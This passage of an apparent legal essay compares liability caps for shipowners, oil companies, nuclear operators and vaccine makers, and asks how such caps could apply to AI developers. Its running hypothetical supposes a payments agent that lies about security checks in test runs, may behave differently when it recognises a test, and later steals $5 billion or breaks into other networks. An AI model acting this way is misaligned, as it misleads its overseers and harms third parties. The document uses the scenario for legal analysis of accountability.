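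Synergy accused the Justice Department of turning an accident into a crime, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Prosecutors have not charged Grace Ocean.

Even if Nair told the truth, the companies would have struggled to prove that they lacked constructive knowledge. Synergy's shore staff were in touch with the ship at least daily and could monitor its machinery remotely. Its managers inspected the ship twice a year, for at least a week each time. A photograph they took in August 2023 showed the pump's gauges registering pressure. Synergy had no policy on using the pump, and the crew of at least one other ship it managed had used one the same way. The NTSB concluded that the company's oversight was inadequate. Such a finding would do little to break the 1976 limit, but it is close to what an American claimant needs.

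The companies' best defence was probably causation. The claimants had to connect the managers' knowledge to a fault that helped cause the collision. The main engine had already shut down after the first blackout, and the crew never restarted it. If the ship would have hit the bridge anyway, it would not matter what anyone knew about the pump, and the claimants would have had to argue that managers should have found the loose wire. That would have been harder, because the crew had inspected the switchboard three days earlier and reported nothing wrong. However, the NTSB thought that thermal imaging might have revealed the fault.

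Congress wrote the cap for owners, so the judge also had to consider whether it could extend to a manager such as Synergy, an issue Squire Patton Boggs' *Without Limits* discusses. Grace Ocean, the owner, had delegated the running of the ship. But an owner can't normally keep its cap by handing management to another company and staying ignorant, because courts have often treated a managing agent's knowledge as the owner's.

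### Settlements instead of a ruling

The court never decided whether the cap applied. Judge James Bredar had scheduled a trial without a jury for 1 June 2026, and The Maritime Executive reported that its first phase would cover the companies' right to limit liability. The companies asked him to delay the trial because of the indictment, and he refused in May. By the weekend before the trial, they had settled with the injured survivors and the families of the dead, on undisclosed terms. The companies then asked again for a delay, and the remaining parties agreed. Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026). Baltimore's lawyers wanted to wait for the criminal case, arguing that a conviction would show conclusively that the companies could not use the cap.

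The largest settlement was with Maryland, for $2.25 billion, more than 50 times the cap the companies had asked for. Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) says the state considered the companies' resources and insurance limits before concluding that it could not get more. The companies also settled with the federal government for about $100 million and, according to The Maritime Executive's *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali’s Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts*, with the bridge's insurer for $350 million.

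The companies did not admit wrongdoing in any of the civil settlements, so the settlements don't establish that any manager knew about the pump. But the companies are unlikely to have agreed to these sums if they had been confident of paying only $43.7 million in total. The risk of losing the cap must have been a large part of the reason they agreed, though the criminal investigation and public anger over the deaths presumably also put pressure on them.

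The convention's cap would probably have given Maryland much less. Under the higher limits that many maritime countries now apply, a ship of the Dali's size would have a combined cap of roughly $175 million for deaths and property. That is four times what the companies proposed, but the claimants would have had almost no chance of breaking the cap on the investigators' findings. The bargain behind the convention's strict test works badly when a single accident costs billions.

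On 25 August Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses. A 1927 Supreme Court decision generally prevents people from recovering such losses when the negligence damaged only someone else's property (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). Longshoremen who lost work and a sugar refiner whose business suffered would therefore have recovered nothing even if the companies had lost the cap. Claims for a damaged water main, polluted shorelines and some cargo survived. By early December no ruling on the cap had appeared. The companies were trying to revive their lawsuit against the shipbuilder (Law360, *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*).

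### Low limits and new exceptions

A very low cap gives victims a strong reason to dispute what the owner knew. After the Titanic sank in 1912, its owners asked American courts to limit their liability to about $92,000, mostly the value of the recovered lifeboats and the money paid for the voyage. Claims totalled about $16 million. The company said it could not have foreseen the disaster, but its managing director, J. Bruce Ismay, had been aboard and had seen an ice warning. The Supreme Court ruled that the foreign owners could invoke the Act, and they later settled for $664,000, according to the USITC, a federal trade agency.

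After later disasters, Congress changed who can recover and how much, but largely kept the test of privity or knowledge. It created the separate minimum for deaths and injuries in 1935, a year after a fire on the liner Morro Castle killed more than 130 people. In 2019 another fire killed 34 people on the Conception, a dive boat anchored off California. Within days, its owners argued in court that they should owe nothing because the burnt-out boat was worth nothing. Federal investigators blamed the company's poor oversight, including its failure to ensure that someone patrolled the boat at night. In December 2022 Congress removed the cap for many small passenger vessels, regardless of what their owners knew. The exception in the U.S. Code's *Exoneration and Limitation of Liability* (2022) covers boats carrying up to 49 passengers overnight or 150 on other domestic voyages, along with older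 wooden vessels that carry paying passengers.

The Dali has prompted more proposals. FreightWaves' *Bill aims to strip foreign shipowners' liability protections* describes a bill that would raise the limit for foreign-flagged ships, retroactively from the day before the bridge fell. *The Bridge is Falling*, a law review's blog post, argues for a larger fund paid for by owners and their insurers. A larger fund would help more victims than an easier forfeiture test, because they could recover from it without disputing what the owner knew.

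### Which managers would count at an AI laboratory?

Suppose a statute gave the developer of the payments agent a $500 million cap but used the American test. The claimants would have to prove that a fault in testing, release or monitoring led to the $5 billion theft. The developer would then have to prove that no managing officer knew or should have known of that fault. If the head of safety had read the 12 transcripts and carelessly approved the release, the developer would almost certainly lose the cap, although it would probably keep the cap under Article 4.

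A laboratory may have one team that trains models, another that tests their behaviour and a third that protects its systems. The *Coryell* rule would make the head of each team a managing officer for that team's work, even without authority over the whole company. The head of safety's knowledge would count if the testing was at fault, and the head of security's would count if someone had given the agent access it shouldn't have had. An engineer who ran the tests, or who was on call when an alert came in, would usually be treated like a crew member. The court would then ask why the engineer's warning had not reached a manager.

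Splitting knowledge between teams would protect the company less than it does under the convention. If the safety team knew about the lying and the security team knew about the live payments, a claimant could argue that whoever approved the release should have asked both teams, or that senior management should have required them to share what they knew. Managers could be at fault for not arranging that communication, so the court would not have to combine the two teams' knowledge.

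It is harder to decide how much a manager should have found in the company's own records. Synergy's inspectors brought back photographs of the pump and apparently did not understand what the photographs showed. A developer may hold millions of transcripts that no person has read, and the important ones will look obvious in hindsight. A court should therefore ask what a reasonable review would have found at the time. Developers can use other models to search transcripts cheaply, so a manager who never ordered a search is harder to excuse.

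Under this test, a developer would lose the cap only if its managers knew, or had reason to know, of the fault that caused the loss. Knowing that their models sometimes misbehave would not be enough. A developer that finds the 12 false reports, keeps the agent away from live payments and checks its work may not have been negligent, in which case it would owe nothing. Running fewer tests would not protect a developer, because the cap can also be lost over faults that managers had reason to know about.

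The drawback is that such a cap might cover very little. A ship's crew can make a fatal mistake far from the office, and the Act protects an owner that has trained its crew well. At an AI laboratory, managers usually supervise decisions about how to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it. The cap would still apply if an engineer broke a well-enforced rule and gave the agent the wrong permissions. It would probably apply to few accidents in which misalignment was the main cause and the claimants had already proved negligence.

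A drafter would also have to choose a cut-off date for what the managers knew. For deaths and injuries, the 1851 Act treats the owner as knowing whatever the master and superintendent knew by the start of the voyage. That cut-off made sense when owners could not reach their ships at sea, but an AI developer can monitor its model after release and switch it off. If the law counted only what managers knew by release day, a developer that discovered the lying a week later and left the agent running could keep its liability cap.

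## Oil spill caps and the Deepwater Horizon ruling

Under American oil spill law, claimants can recover without proving negligence, and can recover more than the cap without showing what any manager knew. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*, the company responsible for a ship or well that spills oil is strictly liable for removing the oil and for specified kinds of damage, with few defences.

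In exchange, the company gets a cap on its liability. In 2010, the cap for an offshore well was $75 million for damage, and the company also had to pay the full cost of removing the oil. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* (2023) set the present cap of $167,806,900 to reflect inflation.

Under the 2010 cap, a company whose spill cost $400 million to remove and caused $1 billion in damage would have owed $475 million. Claimants could have asked a federal fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, for the other $925 million. A cap for AI developers would leave victims to bear the shortfall unless legislators created a similar fund.

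### How a company loses the cap

The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* lists these grounds:

| What ends the cap | Must it have caused the spill? | What must the company have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Yes | Disputed for gross negligence |
| Breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation | Yes | Nothing |
| Failure to report the spill | No | That the spill had happened, or facts that gave it reason to know |
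| Failure to give reasonable help that officials request with removing the oil | No | Nothing specified |
| Failure to obey certain official orders without sufficient cause | No | Nothing specified |

Under the 1990 Act, a company loses the cap if it, an employee or, in most cases, a contractor commits gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or breaks a regulation. The seniority of the person at fault hardly matters, whereas under the American shipowners' statute a court must decide whether that person was senior enough to count as the owner.

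### The pressure test

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Heavy drilling mud was holding down the oil and gas. Before replacing some of the mud with lighter seawater, the crew had to confirm that cement and steel casing had sealed the well. They used a negative pressure test, which means removing some of the mud, bleeding the pressure down to zero and watching whether it rises again. If it does, something is leaking into the well.

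Judge Carl Barbier reconstructed the test in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). The first readings, on the drill pipe, were abnormal, so BP's supervisors moved the test to a second pipe, the kill line, which showed no pressure and no flow for 30 minutes. Meanwhile, the pressure on the drill pipe had climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there. Both pipes led to the same well, so one reading had to be false. Barbier found that the kill line was probably clogged with a thick, leftover material that BP had pumped into the well to avoid the cost of disposing of it.

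The supervisors and the crew attributed the drill pipe's pressure to a harmless "bladder effect", and at about 7:55 p.m. they agreed that the well had passed the test. No witness at the trial had heard of this effect as a reason to pass a test. When one of the supervisors explained it in an email five days after the accident, a BP vice-president replied with several hundred question marks.

About an hour after the test, Don Vidrine, BP's senior representative on the rig, phoned Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer in Houston, and described the readings. According to BP's own interview notes, Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. The call ended at 9:02. Oil and gas got past the blowout preventer, a set of emergency valves on the seabed, at about 9:38, so there were 36 minutes in which to close the well and repeat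 the test. Neither man ordered this, and Hafle did not check the well data he could see on his computer. At 9:14 Vidrine told the crew to keep pumping seawater. The first explosion came at 9:49. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

### Why the judge found gross negligence

The government and BP disagreed about whether gross negligence requires awareness of the risk. The government defined it as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances required, regardless of the person's state of mind. BP argued that it also required proof that the person was aware of the risk and consciously indifferent to it.

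Barbier chose the government's definition. His best argument came from another section of the 1990 Act, which lets an insurer that has guaranteed a company's payments refuse to pay for wilful misconduct, but not for gross negligence. Congress must therefore have regarded gross negligence as less serious. Both sides agreed that recklessness counted as wilful misconduct, so gross negligence had to mean something milder than recklessness. The debates in Congress were less helpful because members had given conflicting definitions, and BP had quoted some of them selectively.

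The insurance rule also affects what victims can collect. Under the 1976 shipping convention, an owner who loses the cap will usually lose its insurance too, but under the 1990 Act, claimants can get the cap lifted for gross negligence and still collect the guaranteed amount from the insurer.

Barbier thought that misreading the pressure test was grossly negligent because a blowout would be catastrophic, the test was the main safeguard against one, and repeating it would have been a small burden. He did not think that every unreasonable decision on a deepwater rig met that standard. BP also knew that Macondo was a difficult well, and it had decided against a separate survey of the cement, which left the pressure test as the only way to check the cement. Barbier held that this called for even more care in reading the result. As an alternative ground, he found that eight negligent acts, including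 the misread test, together amounted to gross negligence.

An appeals court had recently left the definition unclear, so Barbier also considered whether the two men had been reckless. He found that they had, which also established wilful misconduct. Vidrine later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" to him, but Barbier did not have to find that Vidrine believed the well was unsafe. Vidrine only had to know facts from which a reasonable person in his job would have realised that deaths and severe damage would probably follow. Hafle may have been unsure which test Vidrine was describing, but Barbier still called him reckless because he understood the danger and could easily have found out.

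This is close to the French reading of the aircraft conventions, under which courts consider what a competent carrier would have realised. Under the English reading of the 1976 shipping convention, the same findings would almost certainly have left a cap in place, because nobody had shown that either man actually expected a disaster, and neither was senior enough for his conduct to count as the company's own.

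### The cap BP had already waived

BP gave up its cap in October 2010, almost four years before the ruling, so the ruling did not remove it. BP (2010) told the court that it would pay all legitimate claims regardless of the limit and had already paid many times that amount, but it denied gross negligence. The ruling is still good evidence of how a court would apply the cap, since Barbier held that gross negligence means the same in the 1990 Act as in the Clean Water Act, the statute he was applying. However, other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's interpretation.

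Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean, whose subsidiaries owned the rig and employed its crew, and 3% to Halliburton, which cemented the well and helped monitor it. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent.

The ruling immediately raised the maximum penalty BP faced under the Clean Water Act, which is separate from compensation. Without gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the maximum was $1,100 for each barrel spilled. With either, it was $4,000 or $4,300, depending on which of two regulations applied. JD Supra put BP's exposure at up to $18 billion. In January 2015, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) found that 3.19 million barrels counted towards penalties, which made the maximum about $13.7 billion at $4,300 a barrel.

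Later in 2015 BP agreed to pay the federal government and five Gulf states about $20.8 billion, including a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion, or roughly $1,720 a barrel. Without the finding of gross negligence and wilful misconduct, the penalty could not have exceeded about $3.5 billion, so the finding probably cost BP at least $2 billion.

Whether Barbier could attribute Vidrine and Hafle's conduct to BP depended on which rule he was applying. BP argued that their conduct could count towards the penalties only if the company had authorised or approved it. Barbier rejected this, partly because Congress had deleted a requirement of "privity and knowledge" from the Clean Water Act's penalty rules in 1990. But for punitive damages, he had to follow an appeals court rule that requires fault in corporate policy or among the officials who make it. Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy, so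 BP owed no punitive damages. Barbier plainly thought this was artificial, remarking that the oil and gas would presumably have behaved the same way if an executive had misread the test.

Transocean had not waived its own cap under the 1851 Act, but lost it despite being merely negligent. One reason was that the company knew its crews lacked training in using the diverter, which could have sent the escaping gas overboard.

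### When a developer explains away an evaluation

A developer could make a similar mistake with the payments agent that lied in 12 of 400 test runs. Someone on the team might suggest that the agent lied only because it recognised the test as artificial. The team then runs a different evaluation, gets a clean result and approves the release. A colleague points out that the second evaluation gave the agent no reason to lie, but nobody repeats the first one under more realistic conditions. BP's supervisors also preferred the reassuring measurement to the alarming one, and Vidrine ignored a colleague who saw the problem.

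The comparison fails on the standard of care. Federal regulations did not explicitly require the negative pressure test in 2010, but all the experts agreed on what counted as passing it. Any pressure, flow or inconclusive result meant failure. AI developers have not agreed on how many lies in 400 runs should stop a release, or on how realistic a test has to be, and an extreme departure from the standard of care is hard to prove when the industry hasn't settled what the standard is.

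The developer's explanation might also be right. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and test environments have faults. BP's investigators, by contrast, could find no evidence that a bladder effect was possible. A developer that adopts a plausible explanation after checking it has not been grossly negligent, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong. The case against the developer is much stronger if it could easily have checked and didn't.

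A developer can partly supply the missing standard itself. If its safety plan blocks any release after more than five false reports in 400 runs, and its managers approve the agent after 12, a court can judge them by that pass mark. But developers would then have a reason to keep their plans vague. A legislature that wants gross negligence to end the cap should probably have a regulator or standards body set some of the pass marks.

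Barbier's treatment of the missing cement survey is easier to apply to AI. A developer that cuts its testing short should have less freedom to dismiss the bad results it does get. This would make running fewer tests less advantageous, but it would not help if the developer ran no relevant test.

### Broken regulations

A regulatory violation can be easier to prove than gross negligence, because nobody has to decide how far the company fell below the proper standard. It can also end the cap for much less serious conduct. Barbier found that Transocean's crew broke a federal well-control rule when they failed to check for flow and close the well at 9:31 p.m. He considered this only negligent, but it would probably still have ended BP's cap, if BP had kept it, because Transocean was BP's contractor and the failure helped cause the spill.

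How easily a company loses the cap therefore depends on how regulators write the rules. One rule that BP broke required it to work in a "safe and workmanlike manner", which is hardly different from telling it not to be negligent. Another required a company's cementing programme to prevent fluids from escaping through the well into the sea. In 2012 Barbier ruled that breaching the cementing rule did not end the cap, reasoning that the rule amounted to a ban on oil spills. In 2014 he reversed himself, saying he now understood the importance of cementing far better.

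His first answer is the better guide for drafting a new statute. If breaking a regulation forfeits the cap, and the regulation forbids the accident itself, almost every accident will forfeit the cap. A cap for AI developers would have the same problem if it depended on obeying a rule that models must not cause catastrophic harm. It would be more useful if it depended on specific precautions, such as having a person read every test transcript that monitoring software flags.

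Companies could reasonably object that a trivial breach, such as filing a form late, might cost them billions of dollars. The 1990 Act deals with this by requiring that the breach proximately caused the spill, meaning roughly that the spill was its direct and foreseeable result. A late form would almost never meet that test. Under the same rule, a developer would keep its cap if it published its system card two days late, but could lose it if it gave agents access to live payments before a required security review.

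Requiring proof of causation is only a partial answer. It excludes breaches that made no difference, but a small lapse by one technician can cause a disaster, and the Act makes no allowance for how minor the lapse was or how hard the company had tried to prevent it. Causation is also difficult to prove when the broken rule required a test. If a developer skipped a compulsory evaluation, claimants would have to show that the evaluation would have exposed the agent's lying and that the developer would then have held the agent back, so the developer would benefit from the uncertainty it had created. A statute could avoid this by making the developer prove that the missing test would have made no difference.

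### Silence after the accident

A company that fails to report a spill loses the cap even if a prompt report would not have reduced the damage. Claimants have to prove only that the company knew, or had reason to know, that oil had spilled, not that it foresaw the accident. Call records and logs will often be enough evidence to decide whether it did know or had reason to.

The penalty under such a rule can be far out of proportion to the harm. The developer of the payments agent would owe another $4.5 billion for a silence that may have harmed nobody. But without the rule, a company whose liability has reached the cap pays nothing for further damage, so it has little financial reason to warn anyone. Early warning matters when an agent is breaking into other companies' systems, because those companies can't shut it out until they know about it.

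An oil slick is also easier to recognise than an AI incident. A developer's logs might record an agent's intrusion weeks before anyone reads them. Before a cap could depend on AI incident-reporting duties, those duties would need to specify whether an unread log gives the company reason to know of the incident.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the duty to cooperate is shutting down an agent or handing over its logs when officials ask. The duty in the U.S. Code covers help with removing oil, but probably not honesty about what caused the spill. BP's published investigation found "no evidence" that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the abnormal pressure, although its investigators knew about Vidrine's call to Hafle. Barbier inferred that they had left out the call to avoid casting more blame on BP. That omission probably would not have ended the cap under the 1990 Act,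 but some other statutes withdraw protection from companies that deceive their regulators.

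## Shields for nuclear plants, vaccines, aircraft and security products

Congress has also passed liability shields that a company loses if it deceives its regulator, and one for nuclear plants that applies regardless of misconduct. The five statutes below date from 1957 to 2005. In each case, Congress feared that lawsuits or a lack of insurance would stop companies from supplying something the country needed.

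| Statute | What the company gets | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 (nuclear plants) | A cap on the combined liability for an accident | Nothing the operator does |
| Vaccine Act, 1986 | No punitive damages if it followed federal rules | "fraud or intentional and wrongful withholding of information", or other illegal activity, related to the injury |
| General Aviation Revitalization Act, 1994 (small aircraft) | No lawsuits over accidents more than 18 years after delivery | Having "knowingly misrepresented", "concealed or withheld" required safety information |
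| SAFETY Act, 2002 (anti-terrorism products) | A presumed defence to lawsuits after an attack | Acting "fraudulently or with willful misconduct in submitting information" |
| PREP Act, 2005 (emergency vaccines, drugs and devices) | Immunity from almost all claims | "willful misconduct" that causes death or serious physical injury |

### Nuclear operators keep their cap whatever they do

The Price-Anderson Act caps the combined liability of everyone responsible for a nuclear accident. Its text makes no exception for gross negligence, recklessness or intent. If an operator caused an accident by ignoring repeated warnings about a failing valve, the same cap would apply as if an unforeseeable earthquake had caused it.

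That figure is high because the whole industry contributes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives the current amounts in its July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million a reactor. If that might not be enough, they owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million a reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' contributions provide more than $16 billion. Beyond that, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public, but guarantees no particular sum.

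Suppose a reactor accident caused the same $5 billion loss as the payments agent. The site's insurance would cover $500 million, and reactor operators would share the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million for each reactor. The operator that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than its most careful competitor. That gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety but does little to punish the one at fault.

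In the worst accidents, victims don't have to prove fault. The standard nuclear insurance policies in the Code of Federal Regulations include a waiver that stops defendants from raising the "fault of persons indemnified" as an issue. The waiver applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what counts as one. It decided that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was not one. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area.

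Without forfeiture, other penalties have to deter misconduct. The NRC can fine an operator or revoke its licence, and a serious accident may destroy a very expensive plant. Courts can also award punitive damages in some cases. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not rule out a $10 million punitive award against the operator of a plutonium plant. Congress responded in 1988 by barring punitive damages against anyone whose liability the federal government has agreed to cover. The government no longer covers large commercial reactors, so the bar doesn't protect their operators, though a punitive award would probably count towards the cap.

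A statute that gave AI developers a liability cap that no misconduct could remove would need another source of similar penalties. Regulators could not punish a developer by revoking its licence if it did not need one to release a model.

### The PREP Act's single exception

The PREP Act gives legal immunity to companies that supply vaccines, drugs and devices covered by a federal emergency declaration, such as those for COVID-19. Claimants can overcome this immunity only by proving wilful misconduct, which the U.S. Code (2011) defines in three parts. The company must have acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", "knowingly without legal or factual justification", and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Claimants must prove all three by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in an ordinary civil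 case. The Act also requires courts to treat the test as stricter than any form of negligence or recklessness.

The payments agent's developer would almost certainly keep its immunity under this test. Its head of safety knew of the risk, but meeting a launch date is unlikely to count as a "wrongful purpose". The exception also covers only death and serious physical injury, so the victims of a $5 billion theft couldn't use it. Congress accepted such a narrow exception because it wanted companies to produce medicines quickly in an emergency, and it provided for a federal fund to compensate some of the people seriously injured by them. Releasing a payments agent doesn't seem comparably urgent.

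### Forfeiture for deceiving the regulator

Under the other three statutes, protection depends mainly on what the company told the government. The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over accidents more than 18 years after delivery, with a separate 18-year period for each replacement part. The maker loses this protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration, or concealed or withheld required information from it. The information must be material to the aircraft's operation, performance or maintenance, and causally related to the harm. Claimants must set out the facts of the deception when they sue, but they only have to meet the ordinary standard of proof. A House version of the bill would have required clear and convincing evidence.

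The 1994 Act's 18-year limit does not apply to people who were not aboard the aircraft, so they can sue after that time even if the maker deceived no one. If a stranger's AI agent damages a hospital's network, the hospital is in much the same position as someone whose house is hit by a plane, since neither chose the product or had a chance to refuse it.

The SAFETY Act encourages companies to sell products such as bomb detectors by limiting their liability after a terrorist attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), a seller's liability cannot exceed the insurance the Act requires it to carry. If a product also passes a fuller review by the Secretary of Homeland Security, its seller is presumed to have the government contractor defence, which normally protects a company that built what the government approved and warned the government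 of dangers the company knew about. Only fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's submission defeats this presumption, and the Act states no exception to the cap even for that. To pass the review, however, the seller must carry out safety and hazard analyses and submit them.

No court had tested these protections by December 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The casino company MGM Resorts invoked the Act after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but settled with the victims before a court ruled on it.

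Under the Vaccine Act, most people with vaccine injuries must first go to a no-fault compensation programme. If they reject its decision and sue, a maker that complied with federal requirements owes no punitive damages unless it committed fraud, wrongfully withheld information during or after the approval process, or otherwise broke the law in a way related to the injury. Because withholding after approval counts, the Act avoids the defect of a rule that considers only what a company knew on release day. A maker that commits fraud or wrongfully withholds information also loses a presumption that its warnings were adequate.

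A separate part of the Vaccine Act protects makers from ordinary damages for unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court read it broadly in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The parents of a girl who had seizures after a routine vaccination argued that the maker should have developed a safer vaccine. The Court held by six votes to two that the Act bars all claims that blame a vaccine's design for side effects, so it made no difference whether the maker knew of a safer alternative. Justice Sotomayor dissented, objecting that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept their designs up to date with the science.

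### A developer that tells the truth and releases anyway

Deception is often easier to prove than awareness of a probable disaster. Suppose a statute required AI developers to report every test in which an agent lied about a security check. The developer of the payments agent finds 12 such lies in 400 runs and reports none. A claimant can compare the test log with the report, and does not have to show that anyone expected a theft, that a theft was probable, or that the head of safety had enough authority to count as the company.

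The claimant would still have to show that the omission was deliberate. A report that summarises thousands of runs will leave things out, sometimes by mistake. An email telling staff to drop the 12 runs would be very strong evidence. If one team ran the tests and another wrote the report without seeing the results, the claimant might not be able to prove that anyone lied. The 1994 Act is also unclear on whether an omission must be deliberate, because "knowingly" plainly applies to misrepresenting information but less plainly to withholding it.

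By far the biggest gap in a rule based on deception is that a developer keeps its shield after a reckless decision, as long as it deceived nobody. The developer could report all 12 lies, explain that customers could lose a great deal of money, and release the agent the next morning without losing its shield.

The gap matters less for vaccines and aircraft because the regulator can act on what it learns. A company that tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious danger will often have to fix the product or keep it off the market. If an AI bill makes disclosure a condition of protection but only requires developers to file a report, a developer could report a serious danger, release the model anyway and keep its shield. To prevent this, a legislature could let the regulator block the release, or add a second ground of forfeiture for releasing a model recklessly after disclosing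 the danger.

Forfeiture for deception also favours developers that run fewer tests, unless the law requires particular tests. The SAFETY Act's mandatory analyses are therefore a better precedent for AI than a duty to disclose what the company already knows.

### Who decides that a company deceived an agency?

The leading U.S. case on suing over a lie to a regulator is the Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients said that bone screws in their spines had injured them. The FDA had twice refused to clear the device for spinal surgery. The manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into parts, renamed them and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them for that use, and surgeons used the screws in spines. The patients sued Buckman under state law, arguing that the FDA would have kept the screws off the market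 if the application had been honest about their intended use.

The Court held that federal law blocked these claims. The FDA could already investigate fraud, impose civil penalties, seize products and seek prosecutions, and it needed freedom to choose among those responses. Juries in 50 states might interfere with that choice. Companies might also try to protect themselves by sending the agency "a deluge of information" that it neither wanted nor needed. AI developers could easily do this by burying 12 important transcripts among a million others attached to a report.

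Justice Stevens agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had not removed the screws from sale, so the patients couldn't prove that an honest application would have kept the screws off the market. Stevens would have let patients sue if the agency itself had found fraud and acted to remove the product.

Congress can still write a deception exception into a federal shield after *Buckman*, as it did in the Vaccine Act and the 1994 aircraft statute. States have more difficulty writing one that claimants can use. Michigan shielded the makers of FDA-approved drugs unless they had deceived the FDA. In 2004 one federal appeals court held that claimants could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), another let claimants use it without such a finding, reasoning that *Buckman* covered only separate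 claims for fraud on the agency. The Supreme Court reviewed *Desiano* but divided equally in 2008, so its decision set no precedent for other courts.

Defence lawyers still want a broad reading of *Buckman*. Bexis (2012), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, called the reasoning in *Desiano* flawed, while Yeary (2012) welcomed a decision that applied *Buckman* to an alleged fraud on the Coast Guard. Anyone who suspects fraud can petition the FDA, as the Justice Department pointed out in its Supreme Court brief in the Michigan dispute, *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent*, but a petition doesn't compensate the person who files it.

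If a state shielded AI developers unless they had deceived a federal agency, the exception could therefore be unusable. It would be safer to require developers to report to a state agency and to remove the shield from any that deceive it.

The PREP Act goes further than Stevens. If federal drug law regulates what a manufacturer did, that conduct can't count as wilful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action and obtained a penalty or other remedy. This rule spares courts from guessing what the regulator would have done, but it leaves victims dependent on an agency that may be short of staff, or reluctant to admit that a company fooled it. An AI statute could reasonably treat an agency's finding of deception as conclusive and still let claimants prove deception without one.

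### Nuclear insurance as a model for AI

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, has developed the nuclear comparison furthest. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposed that frontier developers alone should be liable, up to a cap and without proof of fault, for harm from AI catastrophes and near-catastrophes. They would have to insure that liability.

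Trout argues that a cap well above what the developer could pay would sacrifice little deterrence. He expects liability above roughly $200 billion to make developers do less business rather than take more care. Developers would also pay for the risk in advance through compulsory insurance premiums. Trout thinks this is important because the companies furthest ahead in AI development may be those that most underestimate the risk.

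The insurers would then monitor the developers. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and recommend improvements, and one of them requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Forfeiture, by contrast, costs a company money only after people have suffered losses.

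Insurers may also judge rare dangers better than governments do. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the estimate in a government report was one in every 20,000. With 95 reactors running, the insurers' estimate implies an incident about every four years, and the government's about every 210. According to Trout, the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

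The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that this would work for AI, because insurers struggled to price cyber risk and AI changes at least as fast. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes much of their point about pricing individual companies, but replies that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic precautions, and that even a premium based on a company's size would discourage reckless expansion. This is a fair answer about how much AI companies deploy, but a weaker one about how carefully they do it, since a premium based on size gives no discount to a developer that reads its transcripts.

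Cover is also scarce. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. The average single-reactor site pays about 0.2%. Trout expects hardly anyone to sell cover beyond $500 million. Trout wants each developer to carry at least about $2 billion, and proposes that developers form a jointly owned insurer or, failing that, that the government force insurers to pool the risk. A second layer as large as the nuclear industry's would be much harder to fund, because five developers would each have to promise $3 billion, compared with $158 million for each reactor.

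*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also warns that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did not meet the legal definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Similarly, a court or agency might well find that a $5 billion theft by a misaligned agent was not an AI catastrophe.

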